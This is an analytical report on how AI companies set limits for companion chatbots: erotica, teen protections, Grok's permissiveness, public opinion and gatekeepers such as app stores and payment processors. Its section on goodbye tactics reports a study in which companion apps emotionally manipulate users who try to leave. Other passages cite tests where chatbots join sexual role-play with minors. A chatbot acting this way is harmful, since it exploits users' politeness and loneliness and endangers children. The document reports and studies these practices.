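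Anthropic sued the government, as Sherwood News noted. An appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September 2026, although a court in California had struck down a parallel one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The demand came from a single buyer that could punish a refusal and turn to other suppliers, so Anthropic's limit was much harder to spread than a limit on products sold to millions of separate consumers.

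Anthropic's safety commitments had more apparent followers. In September 2023 it published a policy promising to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind them. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks of their own. Anthropic moved first, but the British government had asked the leading companies for written safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. The companies therefore had the same outside prompt, and the later ones also had Anthropic's example. Publishing a framework also requires little sacrifice until a company has to stop training or releasing a model.

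Both companies later made their promises depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, three days before the break with the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic kept a weaker promise to consider a delay if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

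This is the replacement argument, and its strength depends on the diversion ratio and on how harmful the rivals are. Anthropic may be right about both, but it has measured neither, and the argument suits a company that wants to keep building. In the same week, Anthropic rejected the argument as applied to autonomous weapons, even though it knew the Pentagon could find another supplier.

### How OpenAI announced an adult mode

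In August 2025 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked Altman to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning. After five seconds he replied, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." The exchange appears in 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. xAI had introduced a flirtatious anime avatar a month earlier, and Altman agreed that such features seemed to increase the time people spent using a product.

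OpenAI had already loosened its written rules. In February 2025 it revised the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to say that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited", according to Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. ChatGPT continued to refuse much of what users asked for.

In mid-October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults in December, under the principle "treat adult users like adults". The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group, objected that nobody should have erotic role-play with a chatbot. The businessman Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and predicted that worried parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT.

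Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He compared the plan to R-rated films, which society lets adults watch. He claimed that a company has no business refusing adults at all, which differs from the replacement argument that refusing would be pointless because xAI sold the same thing. The comparison with films has a weakness, because a cinema can look at a customer's face or ask for identification, while OpenAI planned to rely mostly on its age-prediction software.

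404 Media expected other companies to follow, because OpenAI had the largest share of the chatbot market. Microsoft ruled out a similar plan nine days later, and none of the other large companies announced one in the following months.

### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI first moved the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in early March. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as better personalisation, and that it "still" believed in treating adults like adults (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). On March 25 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature with no new date. OpenAI said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

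Outside accounts, all drawing on the Financial Times, give several reasons:

- **Advisers.** OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the feature. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach".
- **Staff.** Some employees could not see how erotica served the company's stated mission of building AI that benefits humanity.
- **Investors.** Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".
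- **Training.** Engineers found it hard to make models produce explicit text reliably after training them to avoid it. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, and filters did not catch all of it.
- **Age checks.** OpenAI's age-prediction software made too many mistakes.

Reports differ on how often OpenAI's age-checking software was wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% for all users. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* says the software took minors for adults in about 12% of cases. The second figure matters more for erotica. The Decoder also reports that ChatGPT had 100 million users under 18 each week, so a 12% error rate would have opened adult mode to about 12 million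 of them. OpenAI could have set the software to treat doubtful cases as minors, but then more adults would have had to prove their age.

The feature had faced opposition inside OpenAI for months. Ryan Beiermeister, the company's vice-president for product policy, spoke out against it, according to TechSpot. OpenAI fired Beiermeister in January but denied that the firing was connected to the criticism.

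The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. That fits the earlier formula, since the likely profit was small and the legal risk was large. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, but every reason concerns OpenAI's own product, finances or legal exposure.

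Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode "indefinitely"* (2026) does link the decision to competition, describing it as part of a turn towards core products as rivalry with Anthropic and Google intensified. Neither of those companies sells erotica, so OpenAI did not need it to keep up with them. A month earlier, in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, Kantrowitz (2026) had predicted that AI companies would find it harder to "hold back the love bots" once they had to answer to the stock market. OpenAI was still private, and its investors pushed it to hold back.

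In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that ChatGPT's adult content option still had no release date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. OpenAI has never said it was wrong to want the feature, so it has only postponed the option and could release it if age prediction improves.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

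OpenAI tightened its rules for minors during the same period. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). On August 18, 2026, it began moving every user it identified as a minor to ChatGPT for Teens. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), this version may not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. These rules restrict a companion's manner as well as explicit content, so they go further than most earlier limits on general assistants.

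The technology writer Mike Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, objects that OpenAI has shown it can turn these features off but has chosen to leave them on for adults, which he calls an admission that they do harm. That goes too far, since a feature can suit adults and still be bad for a 14-year-old, but OpenAI's ability to turn them off does show that emotional language in a chatbot is a choice its maker can reverse. Enforcement is a more pressing problem. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media tested the teen version in October and found that its promised guardrails did not work properly.

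Meta moved closest to Character.AI's limits for teenagers. In August 2025, after the Reuters report on its guidelines, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with minors, and in October it announced parental controls. On January 23, 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps until a new version was ready, but would still let them use its general assistant.

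Meta may have imitated Character.AI, since it acted 12 weeks after Character.AI announced its ban and the two limits are similar. But Meta said parents wanted more insight and control, and it was about to face a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms. It also described the suspension as temporary. Legal pressure might have led Meta to do the same even if Character.AI had changed nothing.

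### xAI sold what the others refused

In mid-2025 Grok trailed ChatGPT badly in Apple's app rankings. Former employees told The Washington Post (*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*) that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. They said that, to win users, xAI released sexualised companions, loosened its limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings. xAI seems to have done this mainly because it was behind. A trailing company has less reputation to lose and more to gain from selling what the leader won't, as Sega had when it allowed the gore in *Mortal Kombat*.

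Business Insider describes a female Grok avatar that strips on command and a chatbot that users can set to "sexy" or "unhinged". In January, Common Sense Media (2026) judged Grok unsafe for teenagers, partly because it was poor at identifying users under 18.

Gruber (2026) quotes a report by The Information in which two xAI employees estimated that, by June, pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic. Traffic is an unclear measure of how many people use Grok this way, since one person making dozens of videos could count for more than hundreds who each ask one question. According to the Korean newspaper Herald Business, The Information also reported in the same article that some engineers left after xAI assigned them to build an avatar called Ani instead of working on technical projects. Gruber doubted that investors in SpaceX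 realised how much of the business was pornography.

Some users found even Grok too strict. Gizmodo obtained complaints about it to the Federal Trade Commission, and Novak (2026) took the headline *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* from one of them. A seller that competes by being permissive still has to refuse some customers, who can also go elsewhere.

### Microsoft, Google and Anthropic

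Microsoft gave the plainest refusal. On October 23, 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI division, said of simulated erotica, "That's just not a service we're going to provide", and added, "Other companies will build that" (Fortune, 2025). He expected rivals to supply what Microsoft withheld, as the replacement argument predicts, but did not treat that as a reason for Microsoft to supply it. The limit also covers flirtation and romance, and it applies to adults. Suleyman said this meant Microsoft did not need a separate mode for young people, according to KVIA, a Texas television station.

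Microsoft gave up little by doing this. It sells its assistant, Copilot, largely as a work tool, and Copilot gets under 2% of chatbot web traffic. Microsoft resembles Dell Comics in the 1950s, which refused to publish horror comics but made its money from Donald Duck.

Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars content made for pornography or sexual gratification but allows exceptions for educational, scientific, documentary and artistic purposes. Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 bars explicit sexual content, including erotic chats. Anthropic also requires users of its Claude app to be 18 or over.

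Neither rule on sexual content covers romance without explicit material. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, wrote after OpenAI's announcement that people confuse sexual content with romantic relationships, and that the relationships worried her more because they could leave users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company in many ways". If she is right, romance is the greater risk, yet the written rules are stricter about sexual content.

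Anthropic seems to lose little by keeping this limit. In June 2025 it published an analysis of 4.5 million Claude conversations and found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of them. Refusals must explain part of that low figure. 404 Media reported that people still used Claude and Gemini for erotic role-play even where the terms forbade it.

### Did anyone follow a rival?

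| Date | Company | What it did | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Loosened its written rules on sexual content | Users' freedom |
| July 2025 | xAI | Released flirtatious companions | To gain users, according to former staff |
| August 2025 | Meta | Began training chatbots not to flirt with minors | Press report on its guidelines |
| October 14, 2025 | OpenAI | Announced erotica for verified adults | Adults' freedom |
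| October 23, 2025 | Microsoft | Ruled out romantic and erotic chat for everyone | Danger of such chatbots |
| December 18, 2025 | OpenAI | Published principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Teenagers' different needs |
| January 9, 2026 | xAI | Limited image generation to paying users | Condemnation of sexualised images |
| January 23, 2026 | Meta | Said it would suspend minors' access to AI characters | Parents' wish for more control |
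| March 2026 | OpenAI | Delayed adult mode again, then shelved it | Staff, advisers, investors, age errors |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI | Began moving minors to ChatGPT for Teens | Safer use for minors |

None of the reasons in the table is that a rival had held back. The companies' silence about rivals is weak evidence that they weren't following one another, but the dates don't suggest much imitation either. Microsoft's refusal came five months before OpenAI shelved adult mode, and none of the accounts of OpenAI's decision mentions Microsoft.

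When these companies mention rivals, they usually do so to explain why a limit is hard to keep. Smith warned in 2020 about sellers who would not take a stand, and OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety promises to account for less careful developers. By late 2026 most of the large companies refused erotica and had stricter rules for minors. But Microsoft, Google and Anthropic were already refusing erotica before OpenAI considered changing its policy, and OpenAI returned to its old position without launching anything.

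### Did users move to the permissive products?

Grok's share of daily users of chatbot apps in the United States rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026, according to the research firm Apptopia. Fortune reported that ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% to 45.3% over the same year. Some users may have moved from ChatGPT to Grok, but Gemini, which bars pornography, gained 10.5 points, compared with Grok's 13.6.

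Most of Grok's rise also came before the undressing scandal. Its share was already 12.0% in December 2025 and gained another 3.2 points in January, when daily downloads rose from about 500,000 to nearly 1 million. Kantrowitz notes that the surge began just as news of the images broke. Some new users probably wanted the images, and others may only have been curious about an app in the headlines.

Downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, according to figures from the research firm AppMagic that Social Media Today reported from the Wall Street Journal. The April total is about 277,000 a day, little more than half the rate in late December. The two firms may count differently, but if their figures are roughly comparable, Grok lost more downloads than it had gained from the scandal. Limiting image generation to paying users probably contributed, though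 the bad publicity and the departure of several leading engineers might have too.

Grok also lost ground by other measures. Similarweb ranked it second among chatbot apps worldwide in January and fifth in April, when it had 12.2 million daily users, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). But its share of web traffic stayed at about 3% over the year to April, The Decoder reports.

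The restrictive companies did better. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that only Gemini and Claude grew consistently in the first four months of the year. Claude's American app share rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell by 7.2 points and Gemini's barely changed. Other apps, probably including Grok, must have lost at least 4 points between them to account for the rest of Claude's 11.6-point gain.

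Claude went to the top of Apple's American app chart in the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, so a public limit may have attracted some customers. But Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl that month, and many people wanted Claude for programming. None of these figures shows what people did after ChatGPT refused an erotic request. OpenAI's decision in March took no feature away from users, because adult mode had never opened. The people who wanted it were already using Grok, a smaller app or a workaround for ChatGPT's rules.

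## Is there agreement on what companion makers should refuse to sell?

The large AI companies seem to have set their limits separately, each in response to its own critics and lawyers. For those limits to become a norm, enough people would also have to believe that a company without them was doing wrong. Polls and studies of users give some idea of whether they do, though most of the polls are American and several come from groups that campaign for restrictions.

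### Sexual content for minors

Almost everyone opposes sexual chat between a chatbot and a child. The Institute for Family Studies, which favours limits on AI, polled 2,000 adults for *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, and 93% of Harris voters and 96% of Trump voters wanted to prohibit chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors. The question had "prohibited" in capitals, which may have influenced the answers. But in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), which had no such emphasis, 92% of adults said AI tools should not be allowed to generate sexually explicit content of children.

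Companies' behaviour also suggests agreement on this limit. Meta began retraining its chatbots within weeks of the Reuters report on its guidelines, and OpenAI kept its ban on sexual content involving minors when it loosened its other written rules. A company that breaks this limit can expect criticism and usually backs down, so the limit already works much like a norm.

Companies often fail to keep it, though. In tests that Common Sense Media published in April 2025, companion chatbots joined in sexual role-play with people of any age, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025). *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that xAI put its sexually explicit character in an app that Apple's store reportedly rated as suitable for 12-year-olds. Testers try to provoke bad replies, so their results show what can happen but not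 how often. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Common Sense Media's survey of 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025, comes closer to measuring ordinary use. A third of those who had used a companion had felt uncomfortable at least once with something it said or did, but the question covered more than sexual remarks.

People agree less about how to keep children out. In Common Sense Media's *Adults Overwhelmingly Believe Children Need Age-Based Online Protections* (2026), 95% of adults wanted to protect children from some online material and features, but only a little over half supported age verification for AI. About a third worried about privacy, and nearly as many thought the checks would be easy to get around.

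### Open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI's ban went much further than refusing sexual content, and most parents share the unease behind it. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American parents. Only 18% were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and fewer than a third with casual conversation, but about two-thirds were comfortable with a teenager using one for fun. Character.AI called itself an entertainment company, so a parent might approve of a chat described as a game but object to the same chat described as companionship.

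Politicians and companies also disagree about how much to forbid. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would bar companions for minors altogether (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). OpenAI joined Common Sense Media (2026) in backing a narrower California measure against simulated romance and emotional dependency in chatbots that minors use.

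The case against a complete ban depends partly on what teenagers do with these products. For *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) spent eight months observing Character.AI's official Discord community before the ban. Of the 4,172 people who had introduced themselves there, half gave an age between 13 and 17, and a third gave no age. Among the under-18s, 59% had created at least one character.

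The researchers then analysed 148 posts by minors and found three broad purposes: comfort, creative play and working out who they were. One 14-year-old who loved theatre had invented a troupe of travelling actors. Others said the site had improved their writing. Some modelled characters on difficult people in their lives, such as a "toxic friend", to rehearse or rewrite what had happened. *How do teens really use AI companions* (The Conversation, 2026) argues that the ban stopped this experimentation along with the dangerous chats, and that companies should build better products for teenagers instead.

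Their evidence shows that the ban did some harm, but not how much. People who join a fan community are keener than most users, and nobody measured whether their writing or mood improved. A company also could not easily keep the creative chats and remove the emotionally dependent ones, because the same teenager might have both. One 14-year-old made characters for role-play but also went to them "to rant and vent".

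Some of the community's own members favoured a high age limit. In March 2025, before the ban, users ran a poll on the minimum age for using Character.AI unsupervised. Of about 4,000 voters, 56.9% chose 17 and 6% chose 13, the site's official minimum outside Europe. Older users may have voted partly out of self-interest, since they blamed filters meant to protect minors for restricting their own role-play.

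Surveys give different estimates of how many teenagers a ban would affect. Common Sense Media found that 72% had used a companion, but in Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) only 12% had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. Common Sense Media's definition included role-play with fictional characters, which many teenagers would call a game. Only a minority seem to use chatbots in the ways that worry parents most.

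Opponents also say that refused teenagers will end up on worse services, and the developers who recruited Character.AI's users were hoping to get them. This is a good reason to doubt what one company's ban can achieve, but a weaker objection to the limit itself, because teenagers have fewer places to go as more companies adopt it. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* that a legal ban takes the decision away from parents. But parents can't make that decision if they don't know their teenager uses chatbots, and in the Pew survey 64% of teenagers said they used them while 51% of parents said their teenager did.

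### Erotica for adults

Most registered voters in the US disapprove of companies selling romantic or erotic chatbots, but far more agree on keeping children away from them. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the pollster Morning Consult ran for a group that campaigns for AI regulation, 24% of 2,076 registered voters found it acceptable for companies to offer chatbots that form "romantic or erotic relationships" with users. About 60% did not, and the rest had no opinion. In the same poll, 82% supported keeping under-16s away from these chatbots. The poll combined romance with erotica, so it is unclear which people objected to. It was conducted in February 2025, before xAI released its companions or OpenAI announced an adult mode.

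Attitudes to pornography offer a comparison. In July 2026, 75% of 2,006 registered voters supported laws blocking it for under-18s, according to Change Research's *Voters Back Some Digital Blue Laws for Minors but Not Others* (2026). Blocking it for everyone had 50% support and 44% opposition, with 62% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats in favour. A law is a harsher step than a company's refusal to sell, so some opponents of a ban might still respect a company that refuses.

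The argument from autonomy is that adults may read erotic novels and watch explicit films, and that a private conversation with software harms nobody else. Altman made a version of it when he said OpenAI was not the world's moral police. Participants in the Stanford workshop could not agree on where protecting adults becomes paternalism, according to the report by Linthicum and six co-authors.

One reply is that adults can be vulnerable too. Robert Mahari, of Stanford's CodeX centre for law and technology, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that anyone who is lonely may be at risk from a companion with no needs of its own. He worried that lawmakers would focus on age limits and neglect adults. His argument supports protecting adults in distress more clearly than it supports banning erotica for all adults. There is also little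 evidence that erotic chat harms adults, and OpenAI said it wanted long-term research before going ahead with it.

The autonomy argument is weak against a single company's refusal. When Microsoft refuses erotica, an adult who wants it can use Grok, and Microsoft's staff are free not to make it. The argument becomes much stronger if every seller refuses, because the adult then has no alternative. The film and comics codes kept serious work for adults off screens and newsstands in this way. Someone could therefore approve of Microsoft's decision and still oppose an industry norm based on it.

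### Romantic personas for adults

In the YouGov survey, 78% said they could definitely not have a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and 1% said they already had. Watchmen Daily Journal's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports on a poll of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies. Almost half of the young adults, but only a quarter of those aged 55 and over, thought AI romance would make people happier over the next decade by giving them emotional support.

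The people who would lose most from a limit often speak well of these products. In the Elon survey, 59% of companion users agreed that AI gives them the support they need, and 31% considered their chatbot a friend (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). Few of these users were in romances, and the survey left out people who had stopped using companions long ago. But some companion users are isolated, and the experience of Replika's users had shown how much a sudden withdrawal can hurt.

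Trials suggest that companions can ease loneliness for a while. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) draws on an earlier study in which 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. It reports that such conversations relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. A week is too short to show what happens when the novelty fades or when someone starts to prefer the chatbot to their friends.

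Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a longer trial in 2025 that followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but each person chose how long to chat. Those who chatted most reported more loneliness and less time with other people. The trial can't show whether heavy use causes loneliness, because lonely people may chat more and there was no group without a chatbot.

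The Stanford report, published in September 2026, lists reduced loneliness and social skills practice among the possible benefits, and dependency, isolation and manipulation among the risks. It treats the overall effect as an open question. Anthropic co-organised the workshop behind the report, and two of the seven authors work there. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because it sells a general assistant that people also use for companionship and it already forbids erotic chat. But staff from OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI also took part in the workshop, and the report does not endorse any one company's limits.

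Gill (2025) would put the burden of proof on the companies, arguing in *Synthetic companions, real risks* that companions need evidence behind them before they spread as a remedy for loneliness. That standard is reasonable for an app advertised as a treatment, but applying it to every affectionate chatbot would require proof that nobody asks of novels or online games.

### Tactics that keep users from leaving

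The best evidence of companies working against their users' wishes comes from how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-4o, play the user on six apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a character, said goodbye and recorded the reply. Two people then checked the replies for emotional manipulation. They found it in 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps. The sixth, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the rate to 31%.

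The rates were 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. By this measure, a teenager who left Character.AI for PolyBuzz, its closest competitor, would have encountered these tactics about twice as often.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and each person could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended with either one of the manipulative messages or a more neutral farewell, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

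| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something left to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

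The hint worked best ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). It had a large effect on time, about one standard deviation, compared with 0.38 for pleading. The averages in the table imply nearly 16 times as many messages after the hint as after an ordinary farewell, slightly more than the 14-fold increase the researchers report. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

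Researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative message. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves, and many were just being polite.

Still, the extra time was less than a minute and a half, and the participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they hadn't used before. The study does not show whether people who meet these tactics every day spend hours more on an app. Many users also leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 12% and 23% included a farewell, though more than half of the longest ones did.

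Users are unlikely to enforce a limit on these tactics themselves. Pleading and grabbing made people want to quit, but the hint, which kept them longest, did not. A company could drop the clingy lines that users post on Reddit and keep the hint without losing customers. Outsiders could check compliance with this limit more easily than with most others, because anyone can send an app 200 goodbyes and count the replies that use these tactics, without needing access to users' private chats.

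No pollster seems to have asked about the tactics directly. The closest question comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which asked whether AI companies should have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do, and 90% said yes. Few people would say no to that, and the question doesn't specify what a chatbot should say at the end of a conversation. A report published by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services recommends regulating design features rather than content and letting users choose their own settings. Supporters of adult autonomy could accept such a limit, since a user who has said goodbye has already chosen to leave.

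### How far the agreement goes

Only the limit on sexual content for minors has broad, settled agreement. Keeping simulated romance away from minors has the next most support, including from voters and at least one large company. A complete ban on open-ended chat for minors is more contested, because most parents dislike some uses and accept others. There is no comparable agreement on limits for adults. Most voters disapprove of romantic and erotic chatbots, but they are closely divided over blocking pornography for adults, and younger people are more hopeful about AI romance. Chatbots' manipulative replies to users who say goodbye might attract wide opposition if more people knew about them, but the companies that use them have the most to lose from a limit.

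## Which gatekeepers could hold rival companion makers to a limit?

Wide agreement on a limit does not stop a seller who ignores it. Theatres, comics wholesalers and console makers enforced earlier limits by refusing products that broke them. A companion maker also depends on other businesses for a language model, computers to run it on, a way onto users' phones, payment processing and advertising space. Any of these businesses could refuse to serve it, but some would be easier to replace than others, and some can see more of what its chatbot does.

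### Models and the computers that run them

A developer who rents a model from Google or Anthropic accepts rules against explicit sexual content, even for adults. The supplier can check compliance because every message passes through its computers. In 2021 OpenAI cut off Jason Rohrer, an independent developer of customisable chatbots, after he refused to filter and monitor his users' conversations. OpenAI was less strict in January 2024, when it opened a store for custom chatbots. Its rules barred chatbots "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but reporters found AI girlfriends there within days.

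The makers of open-weight models have far less control. Some attach conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids users to illegally supply obscene material to minors or to skip age checks that the law requires. Others use general software licences such as Apache 2.0, which puts no limit on what people do with the model. A developer's copy sends nothing back to the company that made the model, so Meta would probably learn of a breach only if somebody complained.

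Most small developers rent servers from a cloud company. Amazon, the largest, bans illegal content and anything that promotes child sexual abuse, but not lawful pornography. A host can badly disrupt a service by dropping it. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, over posts that encouraged violence, and Parler was offline for about a month. But those posts were public, and hosts don't normally read the private chats on a customer's server. Few businesses would rent from a host that did.

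### The app stores

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* ban "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and allow Apple to remove, without notice, any app that people use mainly for pornography or for objectifying real people. Apple reviews each app before releasing it and can expel developers who cheat. Apps with user-created content, such as the characters on Character.AI, must keep minors away from anything above the app's age rating. They may rely on the age a user declares, so a teenager can get past the restriction by lying.

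Apple has since written a rule that specifically covers companions. From November 16, 2026, developers must declare whether an app offers dating or relationship features. According to Rechsteiner's *App Store* (2026), these features include any virtual companion that involves users in sexual or romantic content. Such apps must be rated at least 18+, and developers have until January 12, 2027, to complete their declarations, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Sets 18+ Minimum for Apps With Dating or Relationship Features* (2026).

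The rating covers the whole app, so the rule could also affect general assistants. A company whose chatbot flirts may have to either accept an 18+ rating or stop the flirting. ChatGPT has so many users under 18 that OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to avoid the rating by limiting romance. No rival's example has given OpenAI a commercial reason to do that.

Google has not gone as far. Its *Policy announcement* (2025) required apps for gambling, matchmaking or dating to block minors. Its *Preview* (2026) extended the requirement to random and anonymous chat from August 26, 2026, but did not name AI companions. An app that offers dating only as a side feature has to block minors only from that feature. A separate policy makes developers responsible for preventing banned AI output, such as sexual deepfakes, according to *AI in Mobile Applications*, a guide by the law firm REVERA. A romantic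 companion app could therefore be rated 18+ on iPhones but not be on Google's list of apps that must block minors.

Both stores do remove apps. According to Apfelpatient, a German site about Apple, they dropped OmeTV, which connects strangers for random chats. Apple also removed Tumblr shortly before Tumblr banned adult content. Yet Grok stayed available after people used it to undress real women in photographs. Apple may not have thought that people used Grok mainly for such images, or it may hesitate to remove a large company's app. Developers also answer the questions that determine their apps' age ratings. Under the old questions, most companion apps received ratings that let minors in.

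### How payment companies cleared games from Steam and itch.io

The clearest recent case of gatekeepers acting on sexual content is in video games. In April 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, petitioned the online shop Steam to drop *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest. Steam blocked the game in Britain, Canada and Australia, and the developer then withdrew it everywhere.

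Collective Shout said it had found almost 500 other games tagged with rape or incest, and that Steam never answered its complaints. On July 11 it asked six payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, to stop processing payments for shops that sold such games. Four days later Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content" and required developers to meet the standards of its payment processors and their banks, as 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* reports. Steam removed many games, including one about incest between a father and daughter.

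On July 23 itch.io, a smaller shop for independent games, removed all games marked as adult, free or paid, from its search and browse pages without warning creators. Customers kept the games they had already bought. Its *Update on NSFW content* (2025) explained why it went further than Steam. Steam approves each product page in advance, but anyone can publish on itch.io, which had over two million pages and could not trust creators' own labels. Losing PayPal would also have stopped payouts to many creators who had nothing to do with adult games.

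None of the payment companies accepted responsibility for the removals. In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied evaluating any game or requiring any restriction, and said that it allowed all lawful purchases. Visa said that it processed legal transactions and made no moral judgments about them. But according to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), Steam's owner, Valve, said that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and that payment processors had instead passed on objections citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. The rule covers patently offensive material without serious artistic value, and anything else that Mastercard "deems unacceptable to sell".

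Stripe, which handled card payments for itch.io, said its banking partners' restrictions kept it from supporting sexually explicit content, although card networks generally allow such content from registered sellers. The A.V. Club's *itch.io is Reindexing Free Adult NSFW Content* reproduces Stripe's message.

All these statements could be true. Mastercard writes a broad rule, the banks and processors interpret it cautiously because Mastercard holds them responsible for their customers, and a shop that depends on these companies accepts the most cautious interpretation. The result can be stricter than any of the companies intended.

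By August 1 itch.io had begun restoring free adult games. Their creators had to switch off payments and fill in new content warnings, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Itch.io is relisting free NSFW content today*. Paid adult games stayed off the search pages while itch.io looked for other payment processors. Itch.io also published a list of banned themes, and PC Gamer's *Itch.io releases list of the adult content* noted that some of them were legal.

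The removals affected games that were nothing like *No Mercy*. *Last Call*, an autobiographical game about surviving domestic abuse, contains no explicit images but disappeared from itch.io's listings. Steam refused to sell *Vile: Exhumed*, a horror game about a man's obsession with a porn actress, so its developer gave it away. An independent developer who goes by Boarlord told 404 Media that many trans and queer people lived partly on what they earned from itch.io. Some early reports were wrong, however. *Consume Me*, a game about eating disorders, was missing from the listings for an unrelated reason.

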